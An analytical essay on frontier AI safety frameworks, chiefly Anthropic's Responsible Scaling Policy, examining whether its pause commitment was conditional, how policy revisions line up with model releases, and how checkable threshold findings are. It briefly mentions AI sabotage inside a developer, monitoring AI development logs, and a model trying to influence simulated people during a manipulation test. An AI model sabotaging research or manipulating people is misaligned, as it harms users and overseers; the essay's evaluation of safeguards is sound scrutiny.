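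A condition limits what a promise requires now, while a power to amend only lets whoever made the promise change or end it later. US courts often draw a similar line when an employer reserves the right to change an agreement to settle disputes by arbitration. Many enforce the agreement if the employer must give notice of changes and can't apply them to existing disputes. If the employer can change the agreement at any time, even retroactively, courts may decide that the employer promised nothing.

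Version 1.0 was binding, because Anthropic had to publish an amendment before acting on it. If Anthropic had trained a model past a threshold in 2024 without the required protections, it would have broken its policy, even though the board could have amended the policy the day before. The amendment clause is therefore a good answer to the charge that Anthropic broke its own rules by adopting version 3.0, but it does not show that the promise was conditional before then.

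Karnofsky argued more persuasively that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. That fairly describes the footnote from October 2024 onward. But it is much too generous for the first thirteen months, when the only warning concerned an extreme emergency and Anthropic had explicitly rejected other companies' dangerous models as an excuse.

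Even the broader footnote doesn't cover what happened in 2026. Anthropic could use it only if another developer had passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards or was about to. In version 3.0, Anthropic described a cautious developer pausing while careless ones moved ahead, and wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen". It changed the policy in advance instead of invoking the exception. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz compares the old footnote to glass that Anthropic might have to break in an emergency, and says that under the new policy Anthropic is willing to reach dangerous thresholds first. Williams and Freund are right that the footnote made all the old commitments conditional "in principle", but those commitments still applied until the footnote's conditions were met.

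Anthropic's description of the old policy also counts against the conditional reading. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the earlier policy had committed it to keeping risk acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This omits the footnote and so makes the 2024 and 2025 versions sound firmer than they were. But a company trying to escape an old promise is unlikely to exaggerate how strict it was, so the statement is good evidence that Anthropic had understood the promise as unilateral.

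The power to amend a promise does make it less valuable in advance. Anthropic could always remove the duty to pause before it had to pause, so the duty could restrain the company only to the extent that removing it was slow or embarrassing. Karnofsky said it was slow, and that the new version took a year after he began pushing for it in February 2025. He wanted the policy to be somewhat easier to revise, and wanted people to judge each revision on its merits without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. Mowshowitz replies that people's anger about broken commitments was what enforced them.

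Mowshowitz is right that if nobody minds when a company loosens a commitment for good reasons, the commitment shows little more than what the company currently thinks is sensible. Karnofsky's worry is also reasonable, because companies that expect disgrace for any loosening will promise less or cling to rules that no longer help. The two views can be combined. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong and whom Mowshowitz quotes, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thought people should hold the company accountable for breaking its promise.

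### Who encouraged the firmer reading?

Soon after the first version of its policy came out, Anthropic published *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government's interest in such policies. It described the pause commitment as "perhaps the most notable aspect" of a policy the company was "unilaterally adopting", and didn't mention the emergency clause or the power to amend the policy. A short summary has to leave things out, but a government official who read it would reasonably have concluded that Anthropic intended to pause regardless of what its competitors did.

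Some of the company's staff went further. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the commitment, and accused the critic of not having read it. After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger said he had meant that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, also thinks people have taken the comment out of context. They have a point on a literal reading, because the critic had asked about the conditions for a pause, not whether they could change. But someone who was given that answer would probably not have guessed that Anthropic might remove the conditions before they applied.

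Habryka also says employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound Anthropic "to a mast". Outsiders can't check those private conversations. Thomas's account is better evidence because he had reasons to defend his employer and himself. Mowshowitz quotes him as conceding that much of version 1.0 and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 "presented a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than version 3.0 does. Thomas called this poor judgment and included himself in the criticism. He also said the early versions were vague about what a "commitment" was, and that Karnofsky had been consistent throughout.

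People relied on the firmer reading in ways that are hard to reverse. Mowshowitz writes that many people who worried about AI treated the policy as a compromise. They accepted Anthropic building stronger models now because it would have to stop if it couldn't do so safely. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh asked Anthropic's staff whether the company had used the commitments to dismiss critics and recruit people concerned about safety. Thomas answered that the policy had played some role in recruitment, though he thought talk of Anthropic not pushing the frontier of AI had mattered more. Someone who took a job in 2023 partly because of the pause commitment can't undo that decision, however openly Anthropic later changed its mind.

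Some early evidence supports the flexible reading too. The group now called METR had advised Anthropic on version 1.0. A week after that version came out, METR published an essay on policies of this kind, which Karnofsky had helped to develop. The essay discussed what would happen if careful companies slowed down and others rushed ahead. It suggested that a company could reserve the right to continue once it had exhausted other ways to prevent the danger, including lobbying intensively for regulation. The company would then have to tell its staff, its board and the government that it was using the exception and that its work was no longer safe.

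So the idea of an exception for careless rivals existed before Karnofsky and his defenders used it in 2026. But METR was describing what a developer could put in its policy, and Anthropic had just published a policy with a much narrower exception. Anyone who read both documents would have had some reason to think Anthropic had considered the broader exception and chosen to leave it out.

### Clauses that depend on competitors at other companies

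When OpenAI announced version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it openly included a clause like Anthropic's footnote. If a rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements for that kind of danger. It must first confirm that the rival has done so and judge that relaxing the requirements won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's footnote was looser. It also applied when a rival was only about to cross a threshold, and it didn't require Anthropic to remain more careful than the rival.

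Google DeepMind's allowance is broader than either, because in an ordinary release decision the company can consider how much risk its model adds to what is already available. In February 2025 it also warned that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. That is a weak promise, but nobody could later accuse the company of hiding the condition.

Clauses of this kind can weaken safeguards across the industry even if every company applies them honestly. If one careless developer releases a dangerous model with almost no protection, a second can lower its safeguards to slightly above that level, and a third can then point to both. The second and third can each truthfully say that they added little to the existing risk. OpenAI's rule that it must stay more protective than the rival would slow this process but sets no minimum, so a lot depends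 on how strictly OpenAI judges the overall risk. In Anthropic's version 3.0, the duty to match careful competitors applies only if every competitor is careful, so a single careless one is enough to suspend it.

Meta didn't need such a clause when it replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations." It printed the old rule beside the new one and didn't claim that "do not release" had ever allowed release, though people may still think the new rule is dangerous.

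### An open change of mind or a rewritten past

A developer that changes its mind openly describes the old promise as it was, says it no longer applies, and follows the new rule from then on. A developer rewrites the past when it says the old words never meant what readers took them to mean. This reinterpretation can excuse the developer's past actions and let it keep the credit it received for the stricter promise.

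By this standard Anthropic was mostly open. It published the new policy with its reasons, before a pause had become necessary, and admitted that it had previously committed to more. Mowshowitz credits it for this and says that breaking commitments officially now shows more integrity than "silently breaking them later". Karnofsky said the biggest change in version 3.0 was the move away from implied promises to pause, and accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the old policy was binding.

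Other parts of the company's account were less direct. The changelog doesn't list the changes in version 3.0. It only calls it a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement, which discusses the limits of acting alone at length but never uses the word "pause". Kaplan told TIME, "I don't think we're making any kind of U-turn". Whether or not the change was wise, Anthropic did make a U-turn on when it would stop. It had promised to stop whenever its safeguards fell behind, and now promises to do so only if its competitors are well behind or well protected.

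Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should now say it is "intending" to do things and stop using the word "committed". He expects the company to use its rivals' conduct as an excuse to go ahead almost regardless of the risk. But he has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if it ever pauses for an extended period when doing so does it real harm.

When a developer says an old promise was always conditional, it is useful to check whether it stated the condition while it was getting credit for the promise. Anthropic could have told the British government in 2023 that it would pause, but might change the policy if its competitors carried on. That would have been defensible, but the pause commitment would probably not have been the most notable part of the policy.

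## What does the timing of a reading or revision show?

Anthropic dropped most of its pause commitment before any model had triggered a pause. OpenAI published its reading of the autonomy clause on the same day it released the model whose release depended on that reading. Most people would trust an early statement more than a late one, with good reason, because a company that commits early doesn't yet know which reading will suit it.

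But dates are easy to overinterpret. Developers revise their policies and release models so often that a critic can find a launch near almost any revision.

### Twelve revisions and the models near them

The table pairs each of twelve revisions with a major release by the same company. The counts of weakened and strengthened commitments come from Zhu, who did not give them for Anthropic's smaller revisions. A dash marks a missing count or a release date too uncertain to use.

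| Revision | Major release nearby | Weakened / strengthened | Did it loosen something the model would have triggered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 15 April 2025 | o3, 1 day later | 30 / 2 | Probably not, since OpenAI rated o3 below High |
| Anthropic, 14 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, 8 days later | – | Yes, security against insiders |
| xAI, 20 August 2025 | Grok Code Fast 1, 8 days later | 17 / 10 | No, the model exceeded a limit in the new text |
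| Google DeepMind, 22 September 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 57 days later | 17 / 7 | It loosened the AI-research threshold, but little suggests the model was near it |
| Anthropic, 24 February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7 days earlier | 56 / 4 | Possibly, the AI-research threshold |
| Anthropic, 2 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, 5 days later | – | Possibly, the same threshold |
| Meta, 7 April 2026 | Muse Spark, 1 day later | 11 / 13 | Only if the model counted as high-risk |
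| Google DeepMind, 17 April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 57 days earlier | 6 / 10 | No clear case |
| Anthropic, 29 April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, 13 days earlier | – | No, it strengthened outside review |
| Anthropic, 26 May 2026 | – | – | Unclear, the new biological threshold is stricter in one way and looser in another |
| xAI, 30 June 2026 | – | 24 / 10 | Yes, for any model that lied more than half the time |
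| Anthropic, 8 July 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, in hand by 15 July | – | Possibly, the AI-research threshold again |

Five of these revisions came one to eight days before a release. Only Anthropic's May 2025 revision clearly loosened a requirement that applied to the new model.

OpenAI revised its framework the day before it released o3, weakening thirty commitments and strengthening two. The revision looks worst when judged only by that timing and those counts. But OpenAI rated o3 below High in every category it tracked, so the safeguards for High models didn't apply. It made that rating under the new framework, which no longer tracked persuasion, so the old framework could have produced a different result.

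xAI's August revision points the other way. If xAI had been adjusting its policy to suit the launch, it would hardly have included the limit on lying that its coding model then exceeded.

The last column depends on comparing the texts, and even then the answer is sometimes mixed. In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) applied the threshold to a model that could "significantly help" a team make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which keeps the May wording, the model has to replace scarce expertise that a team could otherwise get only by recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. This makes the expertise requirement harder to meet, but the damage requirement is now easier because the weapon only has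 to be comparable to COVID-19. Whether a particular model benefited from the change depends on whether it was closer to the old line on expertise or on damage.

### Why closeness alone proves little

Suppose a developer releases four models in seven weeks, and a critic is suspicious of any revision in the seven days before a release. Those four windows cover up to 28 of the 49 days. If the company picked its revision dates at random, the share that looked suspicious would be:

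(4 × 7) / 49 = 57%

At four releases a year, the same windows would cover 28 days out of 365, or about 8%.

A revision date close to a release is therefore weaker evidence of a self-serving revision when releases are frequent. The following figures assume, in the critic's favor, that every self-serving revision falls in one of the windows. At the fast pace, a date in a window is only 1.75 times as common among self-serving revisions as among innocent ones (1 / 0.57). An outsider who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the revision was self-serving would raise that to 64%. At the slow pace, the ratio is about 13, and the outsider would raise it to 93%.

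Even that second figure is too high, because companies don't pick dates at random. The safety report for a new model has to cite a version of the policy, and the same staff may work on both documents, so a company has an ordinary reason to finish them together. Critics also tend to check every revision and remember the one that matches. If a company makes five revisions on random dates in a year with four releases, there is a one-in-three chance that at least one revision falls in the week before a release.

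The choice of window also matters, because a strict seven-day rule would miss Anthropic's May 2025 revision, the clearest case in the table, by one day.

The date when staff first saw results suggesting that a model would cross a policy threshold may be more useful than its release date, though outsiders can rarely learn when that was. A developer knows about its model long before the public does. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 ahead of its release, Anthropic gave the testers access for ten business days, and Anthropic's own staff must have had the model for longer. A revision six weeks before a launch can therefore be as well informed as one the night before, and it looks much less suspicious.

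A revision gives much better reason for suspicion when it comes close to a model's launch, it loosens a requirement that the pending model would have triggered, and the developer gives no adequate reason for the change. Relevance to the pending model is probably the most useful of these conditions for distinguishing suspicious revisions from ordinary ones. Most revisions loosen something, as Zhu found, and many fall near a launch, but few change a requirement that the next model is about to trigger.

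### Insiders and Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to its ASL-3 security standard, which covers theft of the model. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working for a capable foreign intelligence service. The amended version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections.

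Anthropic made the change close to the release, and it loosened a standard that Opus 4 had to meet. But the company gave its reasons in the changelog. It argued that the biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably defeats the model's safeguards) than by theft. It also argued that employees added little to the risk because few of them could steal the model. On the danger from automated AI research, Anthropic said the main worry was sabotage by the AI itself inside the company, which generally doesn't require theft.

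The second half of that argument is sound, but the first half is weaker because it depends on the number of possible thieves rather than the number of people who end up with the model. One employee who posted it online would give everyone an unguarded copy. Anthropic could answer that such a theft is very unlikely, but a foreign government that wanted the model would have a strong reason to make it more likely.

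The explanation also leaves out why the change came when it did. Anthropic could have made the same argument in October 2024, when it rewrote the ASL-3 standard, or on 31 March 2025, when it last revised the policy. It instead made the argument six weeks later, just before it had to meet the standard.

Most likely, staff preparing the launch had to confirm that the company's security met each part of the standard, and found the part about insiders either badly drafted or hard to satisfy. If the clause was badly drafted, Anthropic would have changed it even if its security had been good enough. If it was too demanding, the company lowered the standard to match the security it already had. The published record doesn't show which problem staff found.

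In non-binding plans from October 2024, Anthropic described an insider threat program, limits on employees' access and simulated insider attacks. After excluding insiders from the standard, it may have kept all of these measures while no longer promising that they would stop a determined employee. In its current policy, Anthropic recommends that developers at the automated-research threshold guard against even malicious employees with the highest access, which fits its argument that insiders matter more at higher levels of danger.

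The revision meets three of the four conditions, and Anthropic gave a partial reason on the fourth. This is moderate evidence that the approaching launch shaped the standard, but much weaker evidence that Opus 4 was unsafe to release.

### Three new wordings in nineteen weeks

The threshold for automated AI research is a harder case, because Anthropic changed the wording three times between February and July 2026.

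| Version | What would cross the threshold | Anthropic's stated reason | Models then in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2, until February | Fully automating entry-level AI research; a second, higher level for dramatic acceleration | To separate two levels of capability | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 3.0, 24 February | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Part of a complete rewrite | Claude Opus 4.6 |
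| 3.1, 2 April | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost; or doubling the pace expected without AI's help | To remove an ambiguity that readers had noticed | Claude Mythos Preview |
| 3.4, 8 July | As in April, but the pace must also be double the fastest sustained pace seen without AI's help | To exclude cases where progress is steady or slowing | Claude Mythos 5 and an unnamed "Model 2" |

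The February change removed the lower level, entry-level research, as a separate trigger. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it was getting harder to rule that level out for Opus 4.6. Karnofsky said he had begun pushing for the rewrite a year earlier, long before Opus 4.6 existed, so the change may be less suspicious than the dates alone suggest. Evidence of when a company began drafting is often more useful than the publication date. Crossing the old lower level would also have required Anthropic to make a case about the risk of misaligned models, a risk that version 3 covers under a separate threshold for sabotage.

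In April, Anthropic described the same edit in two slightly different ways. On its website, it called the changes minor and said that neither significantly altered the policy's substance. In the document's changelog, it said much the same but added that the new threshold involved "some substantive changes" to reflect its underlying intent.

The second description is more accurate. Under the new wording, AI could also cross the threshold by replacing the whole research staff, and Anthropic could act on a doubling that it expected but had not yet observed. Both changes make the policy stricter. But the edit also replaced a baseline that outsiders can check, the pace of AI progress from 2018 to 2024, with one they can't, the pace Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to its research.

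The July edit mostly loosened the threshold. Suppose a company's fastest sustained progress without AI was 10 points a year on some scale. It now makes 14 points a year, and estimates that it would make 6 without AI. It meets the April test for pace because 14 is more than twice 6, but it fails the July test, which also requires it to reach 20, twice its fastest pace without AI.

In the changelog, Anthropic justified the edit by citing the case where progress is constant or slowing and AI is only sustaining it. The imagined company is instead improving 40% faster than it ever did without AI, so the new wording excludes more than the stated reason covers. A smaller edit went in the same direction. The April text required only that the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration", and in July Anthropic changed this to "seems likely to lead". Anthropic did not mention that edit in the changelog,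 though readers could find it by comparing the texts.

Anthropic was close to the threshold at the time of the revision. Its *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the models the company had on 15 July, a week after the revision. A blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), dates the report to 14 August. In public, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the central estimate in the private version was just under two. METR later calculated that one of the private report's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

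The result was so close that the wording could decide the outcome. Anthropic also wrote that its AI models had been "a key factor in the faster trends continuing", which suggests that progress would have slowed without them. If so, Anthropic is nearer to the April threshold than to the July one, though the public figures don't show whether it would have crossed the April threshold.

The July revision fits the suspicious pattern at least as well as the May 2025 change does. It was made close to the time of the assessment, loosened the threshold, and was plausibly relevant to the models Anthropic had at the time, and Anthropic explained only part of it. But four months later Anthropic did something that a company trying to avoid the threshold probably would not have done.

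### The threshold and the stock market listing

In November 2026 Anthropic declared in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met the automated-research threshold, under the stricter July test. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the successive drafts. In the first, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might recognize a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

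The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The policy had allowed Anthropic to rely on expectations since April, so the company didn't invent that reading for the listing.

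Just before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, the wider public heard that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news summary, relays a Financial Times report of the activation. The part was presumably the automated-research threshold, since the same article describes the change in the prospectus.

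Activating the threshold does not automatically make Anthropic stop. At this threshold, the company plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats, to test its models' behavior systematically, and to pursue ambitious security research. It had already launched the security projects by April. Anthropic would have to delay its models only under the clauses that depend on competitors. In the prospectus, it said it was still evaluating the implications and would publish more.

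Critics objected more to the research than to the wording. On 18 November the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement condemning Anthropic's pursuit of recursive self-improvement. Its signatories included the author Steven Pinker and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling prospective investors that self-improving AI was their competitive advantage.

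If Tegmark is right about the investors, declaring the threshold met wasn't purely a sacrifice, because some buyers would have taken it as good news. The listing can also explain the date, whether Anthropic was sincere or cynical. Under US securities law, a company can be liable for leaving an important risk out of its prospectus, so Anthropic's lawyers had a strong reason to settle the question before the sale. The timing may also be due to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, which found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold.

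The more serious complaint is that the declaration may have come late. If expecting a doubling is enough, Anthropic had grounds to consider a declaration in August, when it wrote privately that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The complaint is stronger because Anthropic warned investors that it had missed an acceleration before. Comparing revision dates with launch dates would never catch such a delay, because a developer that decides slowly without revising its policy produces no suspicious date. In Anthropic's favor, Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the threshold had not been crossed in July.

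At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive called for laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but he still described pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, but version 3.4 remained the current policy. So Anthropic had not reworded the threshold again three weeks after declaring it met.

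### Why faults appear when a model gets close

A family might have a rule to call the doctor if a child has a high fever. Nobody asks whether to measure it in the mouth or under the arm until a thermometer reads 38.4°C. The question then matters, and parents who raise it aren't necessarily looking for an excuse not to call.

Safety thresholds work in much the same way. While AI was contributing little to research, nobody had to decide what "double" should be compared with, because every baseline gave the same answer. Once estimates reached about two, different baselines began to give different answers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's later estimate of Anthropic's acceleration as roughly double, with a range from about 1.3 to 3. With uncertainty that wide, any ambiguity in the definition matters. Anthropic admits in its changelog that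 this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and fifteen months of rewording support this, if one counts from the threshold's split into two levels in March 2025.

This innocent explanation will often be true, and outsiders can test it. A company that repairs faults as it finds them should sometimes find that its threshold was too lenient. Anthropic's edits in April and May 2026 fit this, since each was stricter in some respects. The July edit to the research threshold doesn't, but a single edit is weak evidence. A series of such edits, each made just before a model that would have crossed the old threshold, would be hard to explain as repair.

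A developer that finds a fault in its policy while assessing a model can still judge that model by the old wording and use the new wording from the next model on. If the old wording is too confused to apply, the developer can publish its finding under both versions. Readers can then see exactly what the new wording allowed if the findings differ, and the date of the revision hardly matters if they match.

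## Is the reasoning shown well enough to check?

A developer can publish a finding promptly, under the right version of its policy, and still give outsiders nothing to check. "We assessed the model and it is below the threshold" may well be true, but a reader who doubts it can't tell where to look for a mistake.

A checkable argument has six parts. The table gives each part for the invented company, which ran a trial with forty novices using its model and forty using a search engine, and now has to decide whether the model gives novices "substantial" help in making a biological weapon.

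| Part | What the company publishes |
|---|---|
| The clause | The full sentence from the framework, with the version number |
| The reading chosen | Help is "substantial" if the share of novices who finish is at least 15 percentage points higher with the model than with the search engine |
| A rejected reading, and why | "Substantial" could also cover finishing faster. The company rejected this because the clause is about who can make a weapon |
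| The evidence | 12 of 40 finished with the model (30%) and 9 of 40 with the search engine (22.5%) |
| The result that would have changed the finding | A gap of 15 points or more, a line the company set before the trial |
| The remaining doubt | With so few people, the true gap could be anywhere from about −12 to 27 points |

Critics can now make specific objections. A biologist might say that speed matters because a slow plotter is more likely to give up, or a statistician that eighty people are too few.

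An outsider can use the table as a rubric by marking each part as shown, partly shown or missing. Adding up the marks would be a mistake, because an argument without evidence is worthless even if it has five good parts.

### "Has not reached" and "cannot rule out"

The company measured a gap of 7.5 points, which is below its line of 15, so its best estimate is that the model has not reached the threshold. But a trial of this size has a margin of error of about 19 points either way:

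1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 40 + 0.225 × 0.775 / 40) ≈ 0.19

The true gap could easily be 20 points, so the company also can't rule out that the model has reached the threshold. To shrink the margin to 7.5 points, the company would need about 260 novices in each group, assuming the same share of each group finished as in this trial.

What happens next depends on who has the burden of proof. If the framework requires safeguards only once somebody has shown that the model reached the threshold, the company can go ahead without them, and anyone who disagrees has to find better evidence. If the framework requires safeguards unless the company can rule the threshold out, the company must either run a bigger trial or add the safeguards. A company with poor tests benefits from the first rule but has a reason to improve them under the second.

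No test can rule anything out completely, so the second rule needs a number. Suppose the safeguards would cost $100 million, and going without them would do $10 billion of harm on average if the model really were over the line. The safeguards are worth having if the chance that the model is over the line is more than:

$100 million / $10 billion = 1%

If there were a 20% chance that the model had reached the threshold, the company could truthfully say that the model probably had not, but skipping the safeguards would still be reckless.

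OpenAI applies the stricter rule to cyber capability. It rated GPT-5.3-Codex High, and at first treated Astra as possibly Critical, because it couldn't rule those levels out. Outsiders can accept thinner evidence for such a finding, since a mistake would lead to unneeded safeguards, but they still need to see how OpenAI read its policy. In Astra's case, the evidence mattered less than whether "cannot rule out" was enough to trigger the promised halt. OpenAI would have helped outsiders most by quoting the clause on that question and stating a reading it rejected.

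The stricter rule also has drawbacks. Being unable to rule out a danger is a good reason to protect a model, but it doesn't show a government how dangerous the model is, which is partly why Anthropic considered its precautionary findings a weak case for wider action. Safeguards also interfere with legitimate work. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that its cybersecurity filters will continue to block some harmless requests.

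### What sixteen employees thought

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Anthropic's models had scored too high on most of its autonomy tests for the tests to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, describes the survey's questions.

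The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%. Even if all sixteen employees had chosen it, their answers could have supported the conclusion that the model had probably not reached the threshold, but not that the company could rule it out. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

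Five of the sixteen initially gave a different answer. Anthropic followed up with them in private messages and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic put strong pressure on anyone. But if a company questions only the people whose answers suggest more risk, any corrections will make the model look safer. Some of the other eleven may also have misunderstood the question.

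Anthropic then wrote, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." But one of the five had not directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be right, but the accurate count was fifteen participants below 50% and one without an answer. METR (2026) called the miscount a significant issue in its summary of the review and expected Anthropic to correct the report.

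The sample was also small. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers would have said that the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time (0.9^16 ≈ 0.19).

The survey's framing may have influenced the answers. Employees could see from its title and opening line that it would help decide whether to rule out a higher safety level, and the heading above the main question mentioned capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered this a minor problem and worried more that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. A similar error would lead employees to overrate a model, so it doesn't obviously favor Anthropic, but it does make such surveys less reliable.

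Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic reasoned that a model that can't replace an entry-level researcher poses little risk from automated research. METR replied that AI could speed up progress enormously without replacing everyone, for instance by running and analyzing all the experiments while people chose the direction. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields. METR thought this was probably correct but wanted an argument for it.

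METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. This is good evidence, but the public use came after Anthropic had decided to release the model. Anthropic's decision seems to have been right, but the evidence in its report supported it poorly.

### Eight times the code, less than twice the progress

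Anthropic had reworded the threshold, so its later findings were about the pace of research. Benzinga (2026) reports that by August Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to the company's production software. Anthropic still estimated the speedup at less than twofold, but it was less confident than before because scores on its most concrete tests were nearing the maximum.

Other published figures looked much higher. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Anthropic had also reported a fourfold gain in staff productivity from Mythos. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, doubts that figure. Taken literally, the figure means that Anthropic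 would be just as happy with no AI and employees who did four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings. METR has argued that the gain for Anthropic's researchers was plausibly more than twofold.

These figures don't necessarily contradict Anthropic's finding. Suppose AI makes coding eight times faster and changes nothing else. If coding used to take up 40% of a researcher's time, the same work now takes 0.6 + 0.4 / 8 = 0.65 times as long, so the researcher is about 1.5 times as fast. If coding used to take up 60%, the researcher is about 2.1 times as fast. So a reader who knows only the eightfold figure can't tell whether the company's overall speedup is above or below two.

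In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 posed a low risk in this area, partly because its effect on the company's research was "in line with current trends". This is reassuring only if AI isn't already driving the trend. If each new model sped up research by 10% over the last, each would be in line with the trend, but after eight models the pace would have more than doubled (1.1^8 ≈ 2.1). Anthropic also found the model well below its human researchers in ability, and METR's testing was consistent with the company's assessment.

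Two months later, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) rejected it, citing METR's estimate of a speedup of about 1.9. Given that estimate and its wide range, Anthropic could defensibly say that the pace had probably not doubled, but it couldn't rule out a doubling. So the disagreement is largely about the burden of proof, which Anthropic could have settled by saying how sure it needed to be.

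### The biology finding for Mythos 5.2

Anthropic also judged Mythos 5.2 to be below its higher biology threshold, which concerns whether a model can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two are the same underlying model, and Fable has strong biology safeguards so that anyone can use it. Mowshowitz agreed with the biology finding, and the passages he quotes from the system card support it fairly well.

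Teams used the model to write reports on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and exaggerated the originality of small variations on existing work.

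Anthropic was right to give the model's poor judgment a lot of weight, since the threshold is about rare expertise. A leading specialist is valuable largely because they know which plans will work, so a model that saves weeks of reading but can't tell a good idea from a bad one is more like a fast assistant than a specialist.

Mowshowitz's main complaint was that Anthropic hadn't made clear what higher number would have met the threshold. If 3 out of 10 for feasibility is below it, a reader will want to know whether 5 would be too. He thinks these findings are based on "vibes", which he says lead to good decisions most of the time. But if each model is only slightly better than the last, a company with no fixed threshold can keep finding that the latest one falls just short. He also doubted that this method would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

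Setting a threshold in advance only helps if the company is prepared to act when a model reaches it. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run influence campaigns, and the model scored within the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared to be saturated and the model had been trying to influence simulated people. Both are fair criticisms of the test. But if Anthropic would have discounted any high score for these reasons, the test could only have shown that the model was safe. A company that expects to distrust a high score should name in advance the better test it will use to decide whether the model has reached the threshold.

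### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy does well on several parts of the rubric. OpenAI stated how it read its policy, acknowledged the stricter reading and admitted that it had no robust test. But it rejected the stricter reading based on what it had intended, which outsiders couldn't check, and it didn't name a score that would have changed the finding.

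Google showed much less in its two replies to critics of its Deep Think update. As Gallagher reports the replies, Google gave no results and didn't explain why the update wasn't a "material increase in performance". Google could have pointed readers to the additional evaluations it said it had done, even though a short statement to the press can't contain a whole safety argument.

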